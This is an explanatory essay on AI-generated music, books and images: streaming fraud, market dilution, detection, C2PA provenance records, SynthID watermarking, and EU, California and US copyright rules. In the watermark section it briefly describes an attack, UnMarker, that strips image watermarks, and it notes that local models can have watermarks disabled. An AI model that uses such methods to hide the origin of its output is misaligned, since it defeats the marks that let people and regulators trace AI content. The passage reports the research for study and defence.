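curl's security team could run a reproducer and see whether it triggered a bug. A song, a novel or an illustration has no such test, because it is good if people value it, and people value different things. A streaming service can't measure the share of good songs among its uploads, since that depends on who is listening. It also can't easily tell a bad song from one that nobody has heard, because neither has any plays. The only full check uses people's time. At three minutes a song, about 560 people would have to listen for eight hours a day to hear the nearly 90,000 AI-generated tracks that one service, Deezer, receives daily.

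Curating includes several jobs that need different evidence. Whether a stream is fraudulent has a factual answer, because either a person played the song or a bot did. Matching works to audiences can be tested roughly by whether people finish the songs or buy the books that a service recommends. Vouching for quality, as a publisher or prize jury does, rests on the voucher's judgement and reputation.

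### Fake listeners and real ones

The French streaming company Deezer uses software to look for fully AI-generated tracks among its uploads. It found about 10,000 a day in January 2025 and more than 50,000 by November, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* (2025). *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a company announcement, put the daily number at nearly 90,000 in October 2026, more than half of all new tracks on peak days.

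AI-generated tracks get 1% to 3% of plays on Deezer, and Deezer judged up to 85% of those plays fraudulent in 2025. The rate across its whole catalogue was 8%, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. If 85% is right, genuine listening to AI tracks makes up less than half a percent of all plays. AI tracks also account for at most a third of the fraudulent plays, so most streaming fraud still uses other music.

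WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, explains that fraud pays because streaming services divide a fixed pool of royalties. Suppose a service divides $920,000 among 92 million real plays, so that each earns one cent. If bots add 8 million undetected plays, each play earns 0.92 cents and honest musicians lose 8% of their income. The law firm Venable (2026) argues that abundant AI music is dangerous mainly because it changes incentives. A million plays of one unknown song would look suspicious, but the same million spread across 10,000 generated songs, at a hundred plays each, looks much more like ordinary listening.

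Deezer pays nothing for plays it identifies as fake and keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. In July 2026 it also began deleting AI tracks that people had used for fraud or that nobody had played for six months, according to *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* on the Hungarian site PCWPlus.

These rules help keep AI music's share of listening low. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Deezer first took AI songs out of playlists to find out how many people were choosing to play them. The 1% to 3% share therefore doesn't measure how much AI music people would play if Deezer recommended it.

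Listeners on other streaming services may be hearing more AI-generated music than they realise. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Yet of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% brought at least one such track from another service. If each person had 500 songs and AI tracks were spread evenly, one AI track in 600 would be enough to produce that figure.

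TechSpot's *Spotify is deleting millions of AI-generated music tracks to fend off spammers* (2026) reports that Spotify took down 75 million AI-generated tracks in 2025. Deezer identified only about 13.4 million that year. Unless Spotify receives far more AI music than Deezer or had a large backlog of it, much of the 75 million was probably other kinds of spam.

### Whether more books meant more good ones

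Economists make two opposing arguments about a large increase in new works. One is that publishing more books should produce more successes, because nobody can reliably predict which ones readers will love. The other is that a good book may become harder to find, because readers have no more time than before.

New books can give a reader more to enjoy while making it harder to find something good. Suppose a reader browses at random among 1,000 novels, 50 of which would suit them. On average, they look at about 20 before finding one they like. If 4,000 more novels appear and 50 of those would also suit them, the reader has twice as many books to enjoy but has to look at about 50 to find the first. A good recommendation could give the reader the benefit of the larger selection without the extra search.

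In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) tested the first argument on Amazon's ebooks. They took a random sample of 331,360 titles to represent the ten million released from 2020 to 2025. They measured how much people valued each book by its number of reader ratings, adjusted for how long it had been on sale. They also ran an AI detector on 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of the books.

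Monthly book releases rose from about 100,000 before language models to more than 300,000 in late 2025. The share containing AI text rose from almost nothing in 2022 to over 60% during 2025. Books with AI text averaged 5.9 ratings each, compared with 81.9 for the others. Part of the gap exists because AI books are newer and concentrated in certain categories, but they still had 61% fewer ratings when both factors were accounted for.

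The growth in new titles brought more books that people valued, though not at the very top of the rankings. Reimers and Waldfogel ranked the new books in each category every month. In the categories where releases had grown fastest, books ranked below the top 200 were more popular than before, but the top 200 were not.

Suppose, for example, that the quality of 1,000 human-written books follows a bell curve, and AI adds 2,000 books with the same spread but an average one standard deviation lower. The number of books at least as good as the old tenth-best rises only from 10 to 11, while the number at least as good as the old 500th-best rises from 500 to about 820.

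Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The 2025 gain could be from 3.2% to 9.8%, depending on how readily readers substitute one book for another. In January 2026, they had put the eventual gain much higher, at a quarter to a half, but the newest version of the paper, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, calls it modest.

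The paper estimates the size of this gain but assumes that there was no loss. In its model, readers can choose among all the books without any search effort, so an extra book can never make them worse off. If searching became harder, the true gain was smaller and could even have been a loss.

Books with AI text are less popular mostly because newer and less successful authors adopted AI more. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the ones with AI text still did worse, but the difference was only 35% to 40% of the overall gap. Authors who were active before language models have published more since 2024, so the influx of new books has not driven them out.

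However, they may be earning less per book. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-text detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels and matched the novels to daily Amazon sales. Books with more than a quarter AI text made up 20% of titles and 11% of revenue. These books' share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026.

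The number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold and revenue only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling title fell by more than half. This exaggerates the decline because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. It starts almost empty and accumulates titles as they age, and older titles usually sell less.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by counting each book's revenue only up to 90 days after release. Among books without AI text, revenue per selling book fell in seven of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases. It rose by 35% in fantasy, supernatural and horror, the genre AI had reached latest and least. The pattern fits the dilution argument, although readers' tastes may also have shifted between genres for other reasons.

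### What happened when image sites admitted AI work

Image sites provide better evidence of cause and effect. In December 2022, a large stock-image site began accepting AI images as long as sellers labelled them, but it kept them out of pictures featuring real brands. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, used searches for brands as a comparison group and measured what changed across 1,841 search terms:

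| Monthly measure | Change after AI images arrived |
|---|---|
| Active sellers | +88% |
| Sellers of non-AI images | −23% |
| New images | +78% |
| Images sold | +39% |
| Variety of new images | +28% to +35% |
| Predicted appeal of new images | +2% |

Buyers had more to choose from and bought more, but sales per new image fell by about 22%. Some photographers and illustrators could make up for that by producing more, and others left. AI sellers entered small, specialised markets most heavily, and production there shifted almost completely to AI.

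The site already curated submissions by having staff review them for technical quality and originality, and sellers who lied about using AI could lose their accounts. Goldberg and Lam's theoretical model includes a worse outcome, in which AI images are cheap to make but so much less appealing that buyers no longer find searching worth the trouble and leave, shrinking the market. That did not happen here, but it could on a site that accepts everything.

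Attention did shift away from human artists on Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied the launch of NovelAI's image generator in October 2022. A month later, 22% of new illustrations were AI-generated but only 4% of new comics were, because the generator could not keep a character looking the same from panel to panel. Kim and colleagues therefore compared illustrators who didn't use AI with comic artists.

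Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists, and by 14.3% among illustrators who linked to commercial sites, such as paid subscription services. Viewers also bookmarked each illustration less often. Both declines were larger in franchises that attracted more AI images, which suggests direct competition rather than a general loss of morale. If some viewers switched from illustrations to comics, though, the comparison overstates the harm.

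### Whether people can tell, and whether they care

Most people can't reliably recognise AI work. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) summarises experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether short self-descriptions were written by AI and were right 50% to 52% of the time. In another experiment, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Readers of poetry did slightly worse than chance, at 46.6%, and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. People who use language models for writing every day are much better at spotting AI non-fiction.

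In a blind test by Deezer, 9,000 people heard two AI songs and one human one, and 97% failed to tell them apart. If passing meant labelling all three correctly, random guessing would have produced a 12.5% pass rate, not 3%. The songs may therefore have misled listeners. Three songs are also too few to represent AI music.

People judge the same work differently depending on its label. In one experiment that Dibia cites, 565 people liked identical paintings less, and rated them lower for beauty, novelty and meaning, when they were labeled as AI-made. In 13 other experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, disclosing AI use reduced trust.

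These experiments measured ratings and trust, not payment, and someone who rates a painting lower when it is labelled as AI-made might still pay the same for it. On the stock-image site, customers bought clearly labelled AI images at the same price as photographs. But those buyers were mostly businesses and journalists who needed a suitable picture, and they may care less about its origin than someone buying a novel or a painting.

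Book prices don't answer the question either. AI books in Reimers and Waldfogel's sample cost $7.93 on average and the others $16.53, but Amazon doesn't show buyers what authors tell it about their use of AI. Sellers may charge less for books that cost less to make. A direct test would be to offer people the same book or song at several prices, with and without an AI label, and compare how many people buy it.

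### Who gains from choosing

Platforms have the clearest gains. The stock-image site keeps 67% of the net price of each licence, so it benefits when total sales rise even if the average seller does worse. Pixiv earns money from advertising, subscriptions and commissions, so it could gain from extra visitors even while its human artists lose attention. Deezer has begun selling verification by licensing its AI detector to other music companies, but this does not yet show how much buyers will pay for it.

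An established name also helps sell art. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025) describes an auction of AI art at Christie's that raised $728,784. One work by Refik Anadol, who has exhibited at the World Economic Forum, accounted for $277,200, or 38%. Collectors there pay partly for the artist's record and the auction house's endorsement, which remain scarce however many images are generated.

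Artists who succeeded by producing a lot are less protected. On Pixiv, the decline in uploads was especially large among the 1% of artists who had posted most often. None of these studies measured the pay of editors and playlist makers, so the evidence that value moves to selection is much stronger for the companies that own the platforms than for the people who do the selecting.

Recommendation systems already do much of the work of matching music to listeners, but they learn from what people finish, skip and save, so listeners still do the judging, without pay. Goldberg and Lam trained a model on past sales to predict an image's appeal. Given one image that had sold and one that had not, it would rank the sold one higher about 72% of the time. That is useful for sorting a long queue, but the model would still misrank more than a quarter of such pairs, and it can only favor what past buyers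 liked.

Vouching for quality is harder to automate because an endorsement is worth most when the endorser has something to lose. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the publisher Hachette cancelled a horror novel in 2026 after an independent analysis found it was largely AI-generated. A publisher that releases too many such books damages the reputation readers rely on.

### How curation goes wrong

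Recommendation can narrow what people hear. Suppose a service tries each new song on 100 listeners and promotes it if at least 30 finish it. The service will promote a song that 40 people leave on in the background and drop one that 20 people love and 80 skip. *The Influence of Generative AI on Content Platforms* (2024) notes that AI content could either concentrate attention on a few winners or support niche works, and that recommendation algorithms play a crucial part in which happens.

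The evidence on how AI affects the variety and novelty of works is mixed. Variety rose on the stock-image site. *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (Zhou and Lee, 2024) found that as artists used AI, the most novel images became more novel but average novelty fell. On Pixiv, the illustrators most exposed to AI began drawing characters from more franchises, perhaps to spread their risk.

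Fake engagement distorts recommendations as well as diverting royalties. If a streaming service counts bot plays as interest in a song, it will recommend that song to real people. Some of them will let it play, which makes the song look legitimate. The service therefore has to remove fraudulent plays before it uses the data to match songs with listeners.

Reader reviews are also an unreliable guide. Dibia analysed 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that reviewers suspected AI authorship in 4.4% of them, and in 35% of those for books about generative AI. Some reviewers had evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as a general complaint about shallow or formulaic writing, which can harm an honest author with a plain style. The average star rating can also hide well-founded suspicions. The book that reviewers most often accused of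 being AI-generated still had 4.1 stars.

Filtering mistakes harm honest newcomers most. On a day when half of Deezer's uploads, about 90,000 tracks, are human-made, each percentage point in its detector's false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 900 of them. A famous musician's fans would search for a missing song and complain, but a newcomer's song would get no recommendations, and its lack of plays would seem to confirm that nobody wanted it. Watermarks and other records of origin could clear some wrongly flagged musicians, but only those who use tools that create such records.

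A service can give newcomers a chance by reserving some recommendations for randomly chosen new tracks. Trying each of those 90,000 human-made tracks on 100 listeners would take 9 million plays a day. If the service could not separate out the AI tracks, it would need 18 million to test the same number of human-made tracks. Many listeners would skip the songs anyway. It is easier to favour music from labels and distributors the service already trusts, but this again leaves out unknown musicians.

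## Establishing where a work came from

Deezer's detector analyzes a song's sound because most songs arrive without a trustworthy record of who or what made them. If the generator had signed its output or hidden a mark in it, Deezer could check for that instead. But the generator's owner has to provide the signature or mark, and it has to survive copying and editing.

### Signed records

A Content Credential is a signed record that accompanies a file. It follows a standard from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and others founded in 2021. When someone makes a picture with an AI image generator that supports the standard, the generator first writes a list of statements, such as that an AI model made the picture and when. It then computes a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if even one pixel does. Finally, it signs the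 statements and the hash with a secret key and adds a certificate that links the key to the name of the company behind the generator. If the user then opens the picture in an editing program that supports the standard, the editor adds its own signed record and keeps the earlier one as history.

A reader's software recomputes the file's hash and checks the signature. If both checks pass, the holder of that key signed those statements about this exact file. Forging a signature without the key is practically impossible, but the key holder can still sign false statements, such as a false caption. The certificate usually names the maker of the camera or software, not the person who used it.

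A signed record is much easier to lose than to forge. A screenshot is a new file with no history, and many websites discard metadata (the descriptive data stored with a picture) when someone uploads it. Most files never had a signed record, so a missing one is almost no evidence either way. C2PA partly addresses the loss of records by keeping a copy online and hiding a watermark in the picture that leads back to it.

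A detailed record can also reveal too much. Someone who films police violence may want to prove when she filmed it without giving her name. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with people who film abuses, objected that the second draft of the EU's code of practice on marking ignored privacy in its rules on signed metadata. The final version, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), encourages companies to write more detailed records but to leave out private information unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it.

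### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive changes that remove metadata. Google's SynthID adds one to text while the model is writing, using a method described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri et al., 2024). Normally, a program draws one token according to the model's probabilities. SynthID draws several, say eight, and runs a knockout tournament to choose one. In each round, it uses a secret key and the last few tokens to give each candidate a new random-looking score, and the higher score wins. Over many words, the text collects more high-scoring tokens than chance would produce. Anyone with the key can recompute the scores and test for the surplus without running the model.

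When the model can produce only one next word, all eight candidates in the tournament are the same and the scores change nothing. Facts, quotations and computer code leave fewer choices of word than a story does, so they carry a weaker mark. The mark doesn't seem to bother readers. In a live test on nearly 20 million responses from Google's Gemini, users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally.

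Longer texts are easier to test, just as a biased coin is easier to spot after more tosses. Suppose, in a simplified version, that half of all tokens score high by chance and the watermark raises this to 65%. If the test may wrongly flag at most one unmarked text in a thousand, it catches the following shares of marked texts:

| Length | Unedited | After someone replaces half the words |
|---|---|---|
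| 50 tokens | 12% | 1% |
| 200 tokens | 87% | 14% |
| 800 tokens | nearly 100% | 87% |

These rates are calculated, and those in the last column are generous because they assume that each new word affects only its own score. In SynthID, a new word also changes the scores of the next few words.

The EU code requires a watermark in free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, only if the text is longer than 200 tokens. Such text can't carry metadata, so the watermark is its only mark, while images, audio and video normally need both. Bontcheva and colleagues accept that text watermarks may be less reliable and let companies restrict the detector to verified experts. A teacher who suspects that an essay is AI-generated may therefore be unable to use the detector.

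For images, SynthID uses one trained network to spread tiny changes across the pixels and another to find them. Developers design such watermarks to survive cropping and compression, but a determined attacker can do more damage. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) attacked several image watermarks without knowledge of how they worked. Afterwards, detectors found even the most resistant watermark in only 43% of images.

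A missing watermark is weak evidence that a person made a work unless most generators add one. Suppose half the pictures on a site are AI-made, half of those come from generators that add a watermark, and the watermark survives 80% of the time. A picture with no detectable watermark then still has a 38% chance of being AI-made. Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, reported in August that OpenAI uses both Content Credentials and SynthID, had extended them to audio, and planned to add text later. But people who run a downloadable model on their own computers can often switch the watermark off.

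### Detectors

Detectors don't need cooperation from the generator's owner. Developers train them on human and AI texts to tell the two apart by features such as word choice and the predictability of each word. The detector gives a new text a score, and the user sets the threshold above which a text counts as AI-made.

Measured error rates for AI-text detectors vary widely. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) tried seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from the TOEFL English exam, and on average the detectors flagged 61% of them as AI-made. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that the best commercial detector they tested, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse. It did well even on passages of under 50 words and on text run through a tool that disguises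 AI writing. Detectors had clearly improved, but the two studies also used different texts and generators. A school can't assume that either result applies to its own students, or that a good result will hold for text from the next AI model.

As with any imperfect check, a large share of the texts that even a good detector flags will be false positives when AI texts are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 5% of 10,000 texts are AI-made, it flags 450 AI texts and 95 human ones, so 83% of the flagged texts are AI-made. If only 1% are AI-made, it flags 90 AI texts and 99 human ones, and the share falls to 48%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 90%.

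When AI texts are common, the detector's positive results are reliable but its negative results are less so. If 60% of texts are AI-made, roughly the share of new Amazon ebooks with AI text in 2025, about 13% of the texts that pass this detector are AI-made.

The same detector can be much more useful for studying a whole collection, because a researcher can correct for its errors:

true share = (share flagged − f) / (t − f),

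where t is the share of AI texts it catches and f is the share of human texts it wrongly flags. If it flags 5.45% of a collection, the true share is (5.45 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 5%. Surveys of ebooks and abstracts can therefore be informative even if the detector is too unreliable to convict one author. The correction still needs error rates measured on similar texts. If f were really 2%, the true share would be 3.9%.

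Editing makes it less clear what it means for a person or a model to have written a text. One student may ask a model to fix her grammar while another rewrites a model's essay, and a detector may give both the same score. Re-uploading a text doesn't change its words, but re-uploading images or audio can compress them and remove the fine detail that detectors rely on. The EU code treats detectors of this kind as optional.

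### Showing that a person made it

A watermark can show that a model produced something, but nothing equivalent exists for human work. A person can retype a model's essay, and even a recording of every keystroke would show only that a person typed it.

Labels for human authorship therefore rely on promises. In 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched a "Human Authored" mark for books. Authors sign an agreement that a person wrote the text, which allows minor help such as spell-checking. Like a lawyer's statement to a court about AI use, the mark is useful because anyone who lies breaks a formal commitment made under their own name. It is less useful to writers who need to stay anonymous.

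Some cameras can sign a photograph as they take it, so the record begins before anyone can edit the image. But someone can point the camera at an AI-generated picture on a good screen. Sony adds depth information to help detect this. The camera itself can also be faulty. In 2025 a photographer found that a Nikon camera's multiple-exposure function could make it sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued, including those of honest photographers.

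Proof of personhood establishes that a real, distinct person controls an account. The company World does this by scanning people's irises. Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting scans there in 2024. People also can't change their irises if their data leaks. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposes a more private system. An issuer gives each person one credential, which lets them show a website that they are a person without revealing who they are or allowing websites to link their accounts. The issuer still has to check people's documents or bodies when they enrol, which may shut out people without documents.

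Such a credential would have helped curl's team enforce its bans, but it would not have shown whether a report was good or whether a model wrote it. One of the laws announced in *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) has the same limit. It requires public comments at local government meetings to come from real people. A city could check that a person submitted a comment, but could not easily check that the person wrote it.

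### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and must mark AI-generated output in a machine-readable form. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission notes an exception for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone has editorial responsibility.

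These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, but the extension applied only to that duty, according to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

In guidelines published in July, the European Commission (2026) explains that metadata and watermarks that users can't perceive do not, on their own, satisfy the duty to inform people. A chatbot has to identify itself at the start of the first conversation, unless there is almost no doubt that it is an AI. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision.

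Enforcement is uneven. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. National authorities supervise most of the rest. Yicai reports that only eight member states had told the Commission their contact point by March 2026, seven months after the August 2025 deadline.

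The code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can rely on it to show that they comply, while others must convince the authorities that their own methods work. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, signatories must keep existing metadata marks where feasible when their systems transform a file, and must forbid users to strip them. The code does not yet make watermarks easy to compare, because companies can show compliance through their own documented tests until regulators recognise common benchmarks.

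California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026, but the state has since rewritten much of it. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the new law, SB 1000, which has applied since 30 September. SB 1000 extends the act from generators with more than a million monthly users to almost any generator that the public can use in California, with exemptions for some video games and, until 2029, for assistive technology.

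Providers must embed a hidden disclosure with their name, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier. They no longer have to offer users a visible label. They must also provide a free tool that checks whether their own system created or altered an item. Simple edits such as cropping don't count as alterations. SB 1000 renames the tool from an "AI detection tool" to a "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate because a negative result from one company's tool doesn't rule out another company's generator.

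| | EU, Article 50 | California |
|---|---|---|
| Content that needs a hidden mark | Images, video, audio and text | Images, video and audio |
| Visible label | Deepfakes and some public-interest text | No longer part of the act's duties for providers |
| Duty on platforms to show records | None | From 1 January 2027 |
| Duty on camera makers | None | From 1 January 2028 |

The last two rows come from a 2025 amendment, AB 853. According to the National Law Review, it applies to platforms with more than two million monthly users. It also requires new cameras and recorders to let users include a hidden disclosure.

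### Whether platforms keep the records

Tests in 2025 suggest that the duty on platforms will matter. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin, and they had to open the video's description to see it. The publication Indicator posted more than 500 AI-generated images and videos on several large platforms and found that only about 30% received a label. Both tests took place before the new laws applied, and platforms may have improved since.

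The EU's rules don't directly fix this problem, because a platform can still discard the metadata after a provider has marked every image correctly. CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) summarises California's amendment, which requires platforms to detect standard records, display them, and let users view or download them instead of removing them. The Governor's announcement also includes a ban on deleting digital watermarks. Neither rule can restore a record that somebody removed before uploading the file.

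### What a known origin settles

Knowing where something came from is most useful for deciding who is responsible for it. The European Commission expects an AI agent that makes bookings or negotiates contracts to disclose that it is an AI and whom it acts for. It suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets could help prove this. If the agent orders the wrong goods, the seller knows whom to contact. Similarly, under the exception for reviewed text, newspaper readers may never learn that a model drafted an article, but they know which publisher is responsible for it.

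Origin is much weaker evidence of whether the content is true or good. Everyone knew who had written the 2024 paper on AI and materials discovery, so MIT knew whom to question, but readers couldn't judge from the author's name whether the data were sound. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Alpöge made with Claude would be just as correct if someone had posted it anonymously.

Catalini and colleagues expect cryptographic provenance to remain scarce and therefore valuable. A program can easily sign a million statements, whether or not they are true, but signers whose earlier statements have held up when checked are scarce.

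## Judging what machine-generated works count for in copyright and patent law

In copyright law, whether anyone owns a melody can depend on where it came from. Copyright gives the author of an original work the right to stop others from copying it, usually until 70 years after the author's death. A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for about 20 years, but only if the invention was new to the public. People have tried to defeat both rights by publishing every possibility first, with melodies in the All the Music project and inventions in a similar project, All Prior Art.

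### Whether a complete catalogue can free every melody

Damien Riehl, a lawyer and musician, argues that his catalogue works however a court treats it. If machine-made melodies can be copyrighted, All the Music owned its melodies as soon as it saved them, and it has waived its rights to them through a Creative Commons Zero declaration. If they can't, because melodies are mathematics and therefore facts, nobody can own them.

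All the Music illustrates this with two songwriters. The project generates a melody in 2019, and Adam uses the same melody in a song in October 2020. Beth, who has never heard Adam's song, writes the same melody a month later, and Adam sues her. Beth answers that Adam can't own a tune that was already public, just as he couldn't claim one from Beethoven's Fifth.

The first branch of the argument fails in the United States, where courts require a human author. It also conflicts with *Feist v. Rural* (1991), in which one publisher copied listings from another's telephone directory. The Supreme Court held that copyright requires independent creation and at least a little creativity. Facts don't qualify, however much work it took to collect them. A collection of facts can qualify if somebody selected or arranged them creatively, but an alphabetical list of every subscriber does not. A catalogue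 of every melody has the same weakness, because its makers left nothing out and ordered the melodies by a simple rule.

The second branch leaves out the possibility that a melody in the catalogue lacks copyright because no person wrote it, not because it is a fact. Anyone could then use the file, but a person who wrote the same notes independently could still own that version. The court in *Feist* gave the example of two poets who write identical poems without knowing of each other. Neither poem is new, but both are original, so both have copyright. Authors Alliance's *Copyrightability and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes a similar example from the US Copyright Office's manual, in which ten members of a photography club photograph the Washington Monument on the same afternoon. The office would register all ten, even if some were remarkably similar. Adam therefore keeps his copyright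 even if the melody was already on somebody's hard disk. Beethoven's tune is different because Adam would almost certainly have copied it.

All the Music replies that nobody can tell by listening whether a person or a machine wrote a melody. Beth could find out how Adam wrote his melody only through an expensive lawsuit, and he could lie. The project concludes that courts should treat all melodies as facts. That is an argument for adopting a clearer rule, but it doesn't show that the law already treats melodies as facts.

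Independent creation protects Beth too, since she infringes only if she copied. If she did copy Adam's song, the catalogue is no defence, as the law professor Pamela Samuelson pointed out in a comment that TechnoLlama quotes. Beth's main difficulty is proving that she never heard the song. In 1976, a court found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied an older hit in "My Sweet Lord", and almost every song is now online, where she could have heard it. All the Music estimates that defending such a case costs $100,000 to $2 million.

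The catalogue's arithmetic is more useful to Beth than its files. The eight-note phrase in "My Sweet Lord" uses three pitches, which allow only 6,561 sequences. If the 200 million songs that All the Music counts on SoundCloud each had one such phrase, spread evenly, every sequence would appear in about 30,000 songs. A match on such a short phrase is therefore weak evidence of copying. If all sequences were equally likely, a match over twelve notes and eight pitches would have a one in 69 billion chance of being a coincidence. That makes it much stronger evidence, although real melodies cluster around familiar patterns. An expert witness could make this calculation without generating any melodies.

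Courts can also protect songwriters without calling all melodies facts. In March 2020, a judge overturned the jury's verdict against Katy Perry because the disputed pattern consisted of common building blocks that nobody could own. An appeals court agreed in 2022. In *AI, Originality, and Creativity*, Riehl (2024) said that asking first whether two songs sound alike is a trap, because the first question is whether the melody can be copyrighted.

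*Falling Flat* (Huber, 2026), a critique in the *Duke Law & Technology Review*, rejects both branches. It concludes that the catalogue has no copyright, that melodies are more than facts, and that such projects neither free existing melodies nor meaningfully reduce the risk of lawsuits. The first conclusion barely weakens Riehl's argument, because he prefers the second branch. The second conclusion matters more, because if being one of a finite number of combinations made a melody a fact, the same would be true of every poem.

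All the Music answers that language has far more combinations than music, with 1.6 quadrillion possible three-word phrases and only 512 three-note melodies. But three-word phrases also outnumber twelve-note melodies, and American copyright still doesn't cover short phrases. The better argument for freeing a short melody is therefore its length, though that argument would leave longer melodies protected. All the Music also has a fallback that doesn't depend on mathematics and would help Beth more than another hundred billion files. It proposes an early hearing limited to whether the defendant had heard the song, with messages, streaming history and testimony as evidence.

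### When choosing counts as authorship

*Feist* also implies that someone who picked a hundred melodies from the machine-generated catalogue and arranged them creatively could have copyright in the selection and order, though not in the melodies.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) applies the same principle to AI output. Copyright covers a person's own expression if it remains perceptible in the output, as well as a person's creative arrangement or modification of AI material. It doesn't cover material whose expressive details no person sufficiently controlled, and the office concludes that prompts alone don't give enough control with current technology. In a passage quoted by the National Law Review, it compares revising a prompt to "re-rolling" the dice, because the user gets more outputs to choose from but no more control over them.

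Five decisions show where the office draws the line:

| Work | What the person did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* | Named a machine as the author | Refusal, which the courts upheld |
| *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* | Wrote prompts, edited the image and claimed all of it | Refusal, now in court |
| *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic | Wrote the text and arranged AI images | Registration of text and arrangement only |
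| A drawing by Kristina Kashtanova | Drew a picture that an AI model then altered | Registration of the visible drawing only |
| *A Single Piece of American Cheese* | Replaced parts of an AI image | Registration of selection and arrangement only |

The second and last decisions can look inconsistent. Jason Allen entered at least 624 prompts into the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Kent Keirsey, chief executive of the AI company Invoke, turned an AI image into *A Single Piece of American Cheese* in ten minutes, according to Patry Copyright Blog's *Cheese and AI* (2025). The office rejected his application in August 2024 but registered the picture in January 2025.

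One reason for the difference is that Keirsey claimed the selection and arrangement of the parts but not the AI-generated parts themselves, while Allen claimed the whole picture. In its court filing, *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office writes that Allen could probably have registered the picture if he had disclaimed the Midjourney image. The registration would then have covered his later edits. Effort doesn't explain the difference, since *Feist* rejected labour as a basis for copyright.

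The other reason is that Keirsey had more control over his image than Allen did. Keirsey used inpainting, in which the user marks an area, has the model fill it again and picks from the results. He made about 35 such edits, according to PetaPixel's *This is the First-Ever AI Image to Be Granted Copyright Protection* (2025). Allen could only accept or reject a whole image. Midjourney gave him four images per prompt, 2,496 in all, so picking one supplied about 11 bits of information. If Keirsey had four options for each edit, his picks supplied about 70 bits, and he also decided where each piece went. Courts don't count bits, and Allen's prompts carried information too, but many small choices can shape a picture more than one choice among thousands.

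To support its view of prompts, the office notes that the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green owl-shaped pitchers that differed in shape, shade and eyes, so Midjourney must have determined those details. It also compares Allen to a collector who commissions a painting and rejects several attempts before accepting one. Allen responds that photographers own the copyright in lucky shots. But a street photographer who keeps one frame in 500 has also chosen where to stand, what to include and when to press the button.

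The office's position may apply to fewer works as generators improve. In its filing, the office says the case does not concern models released since early 2025 that can edit an existing picture in response to plain-language requests. It found no sign that Allen's first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th. But with the newer models, each request can build on earlier choices, which makes the process more like Keirsey's.

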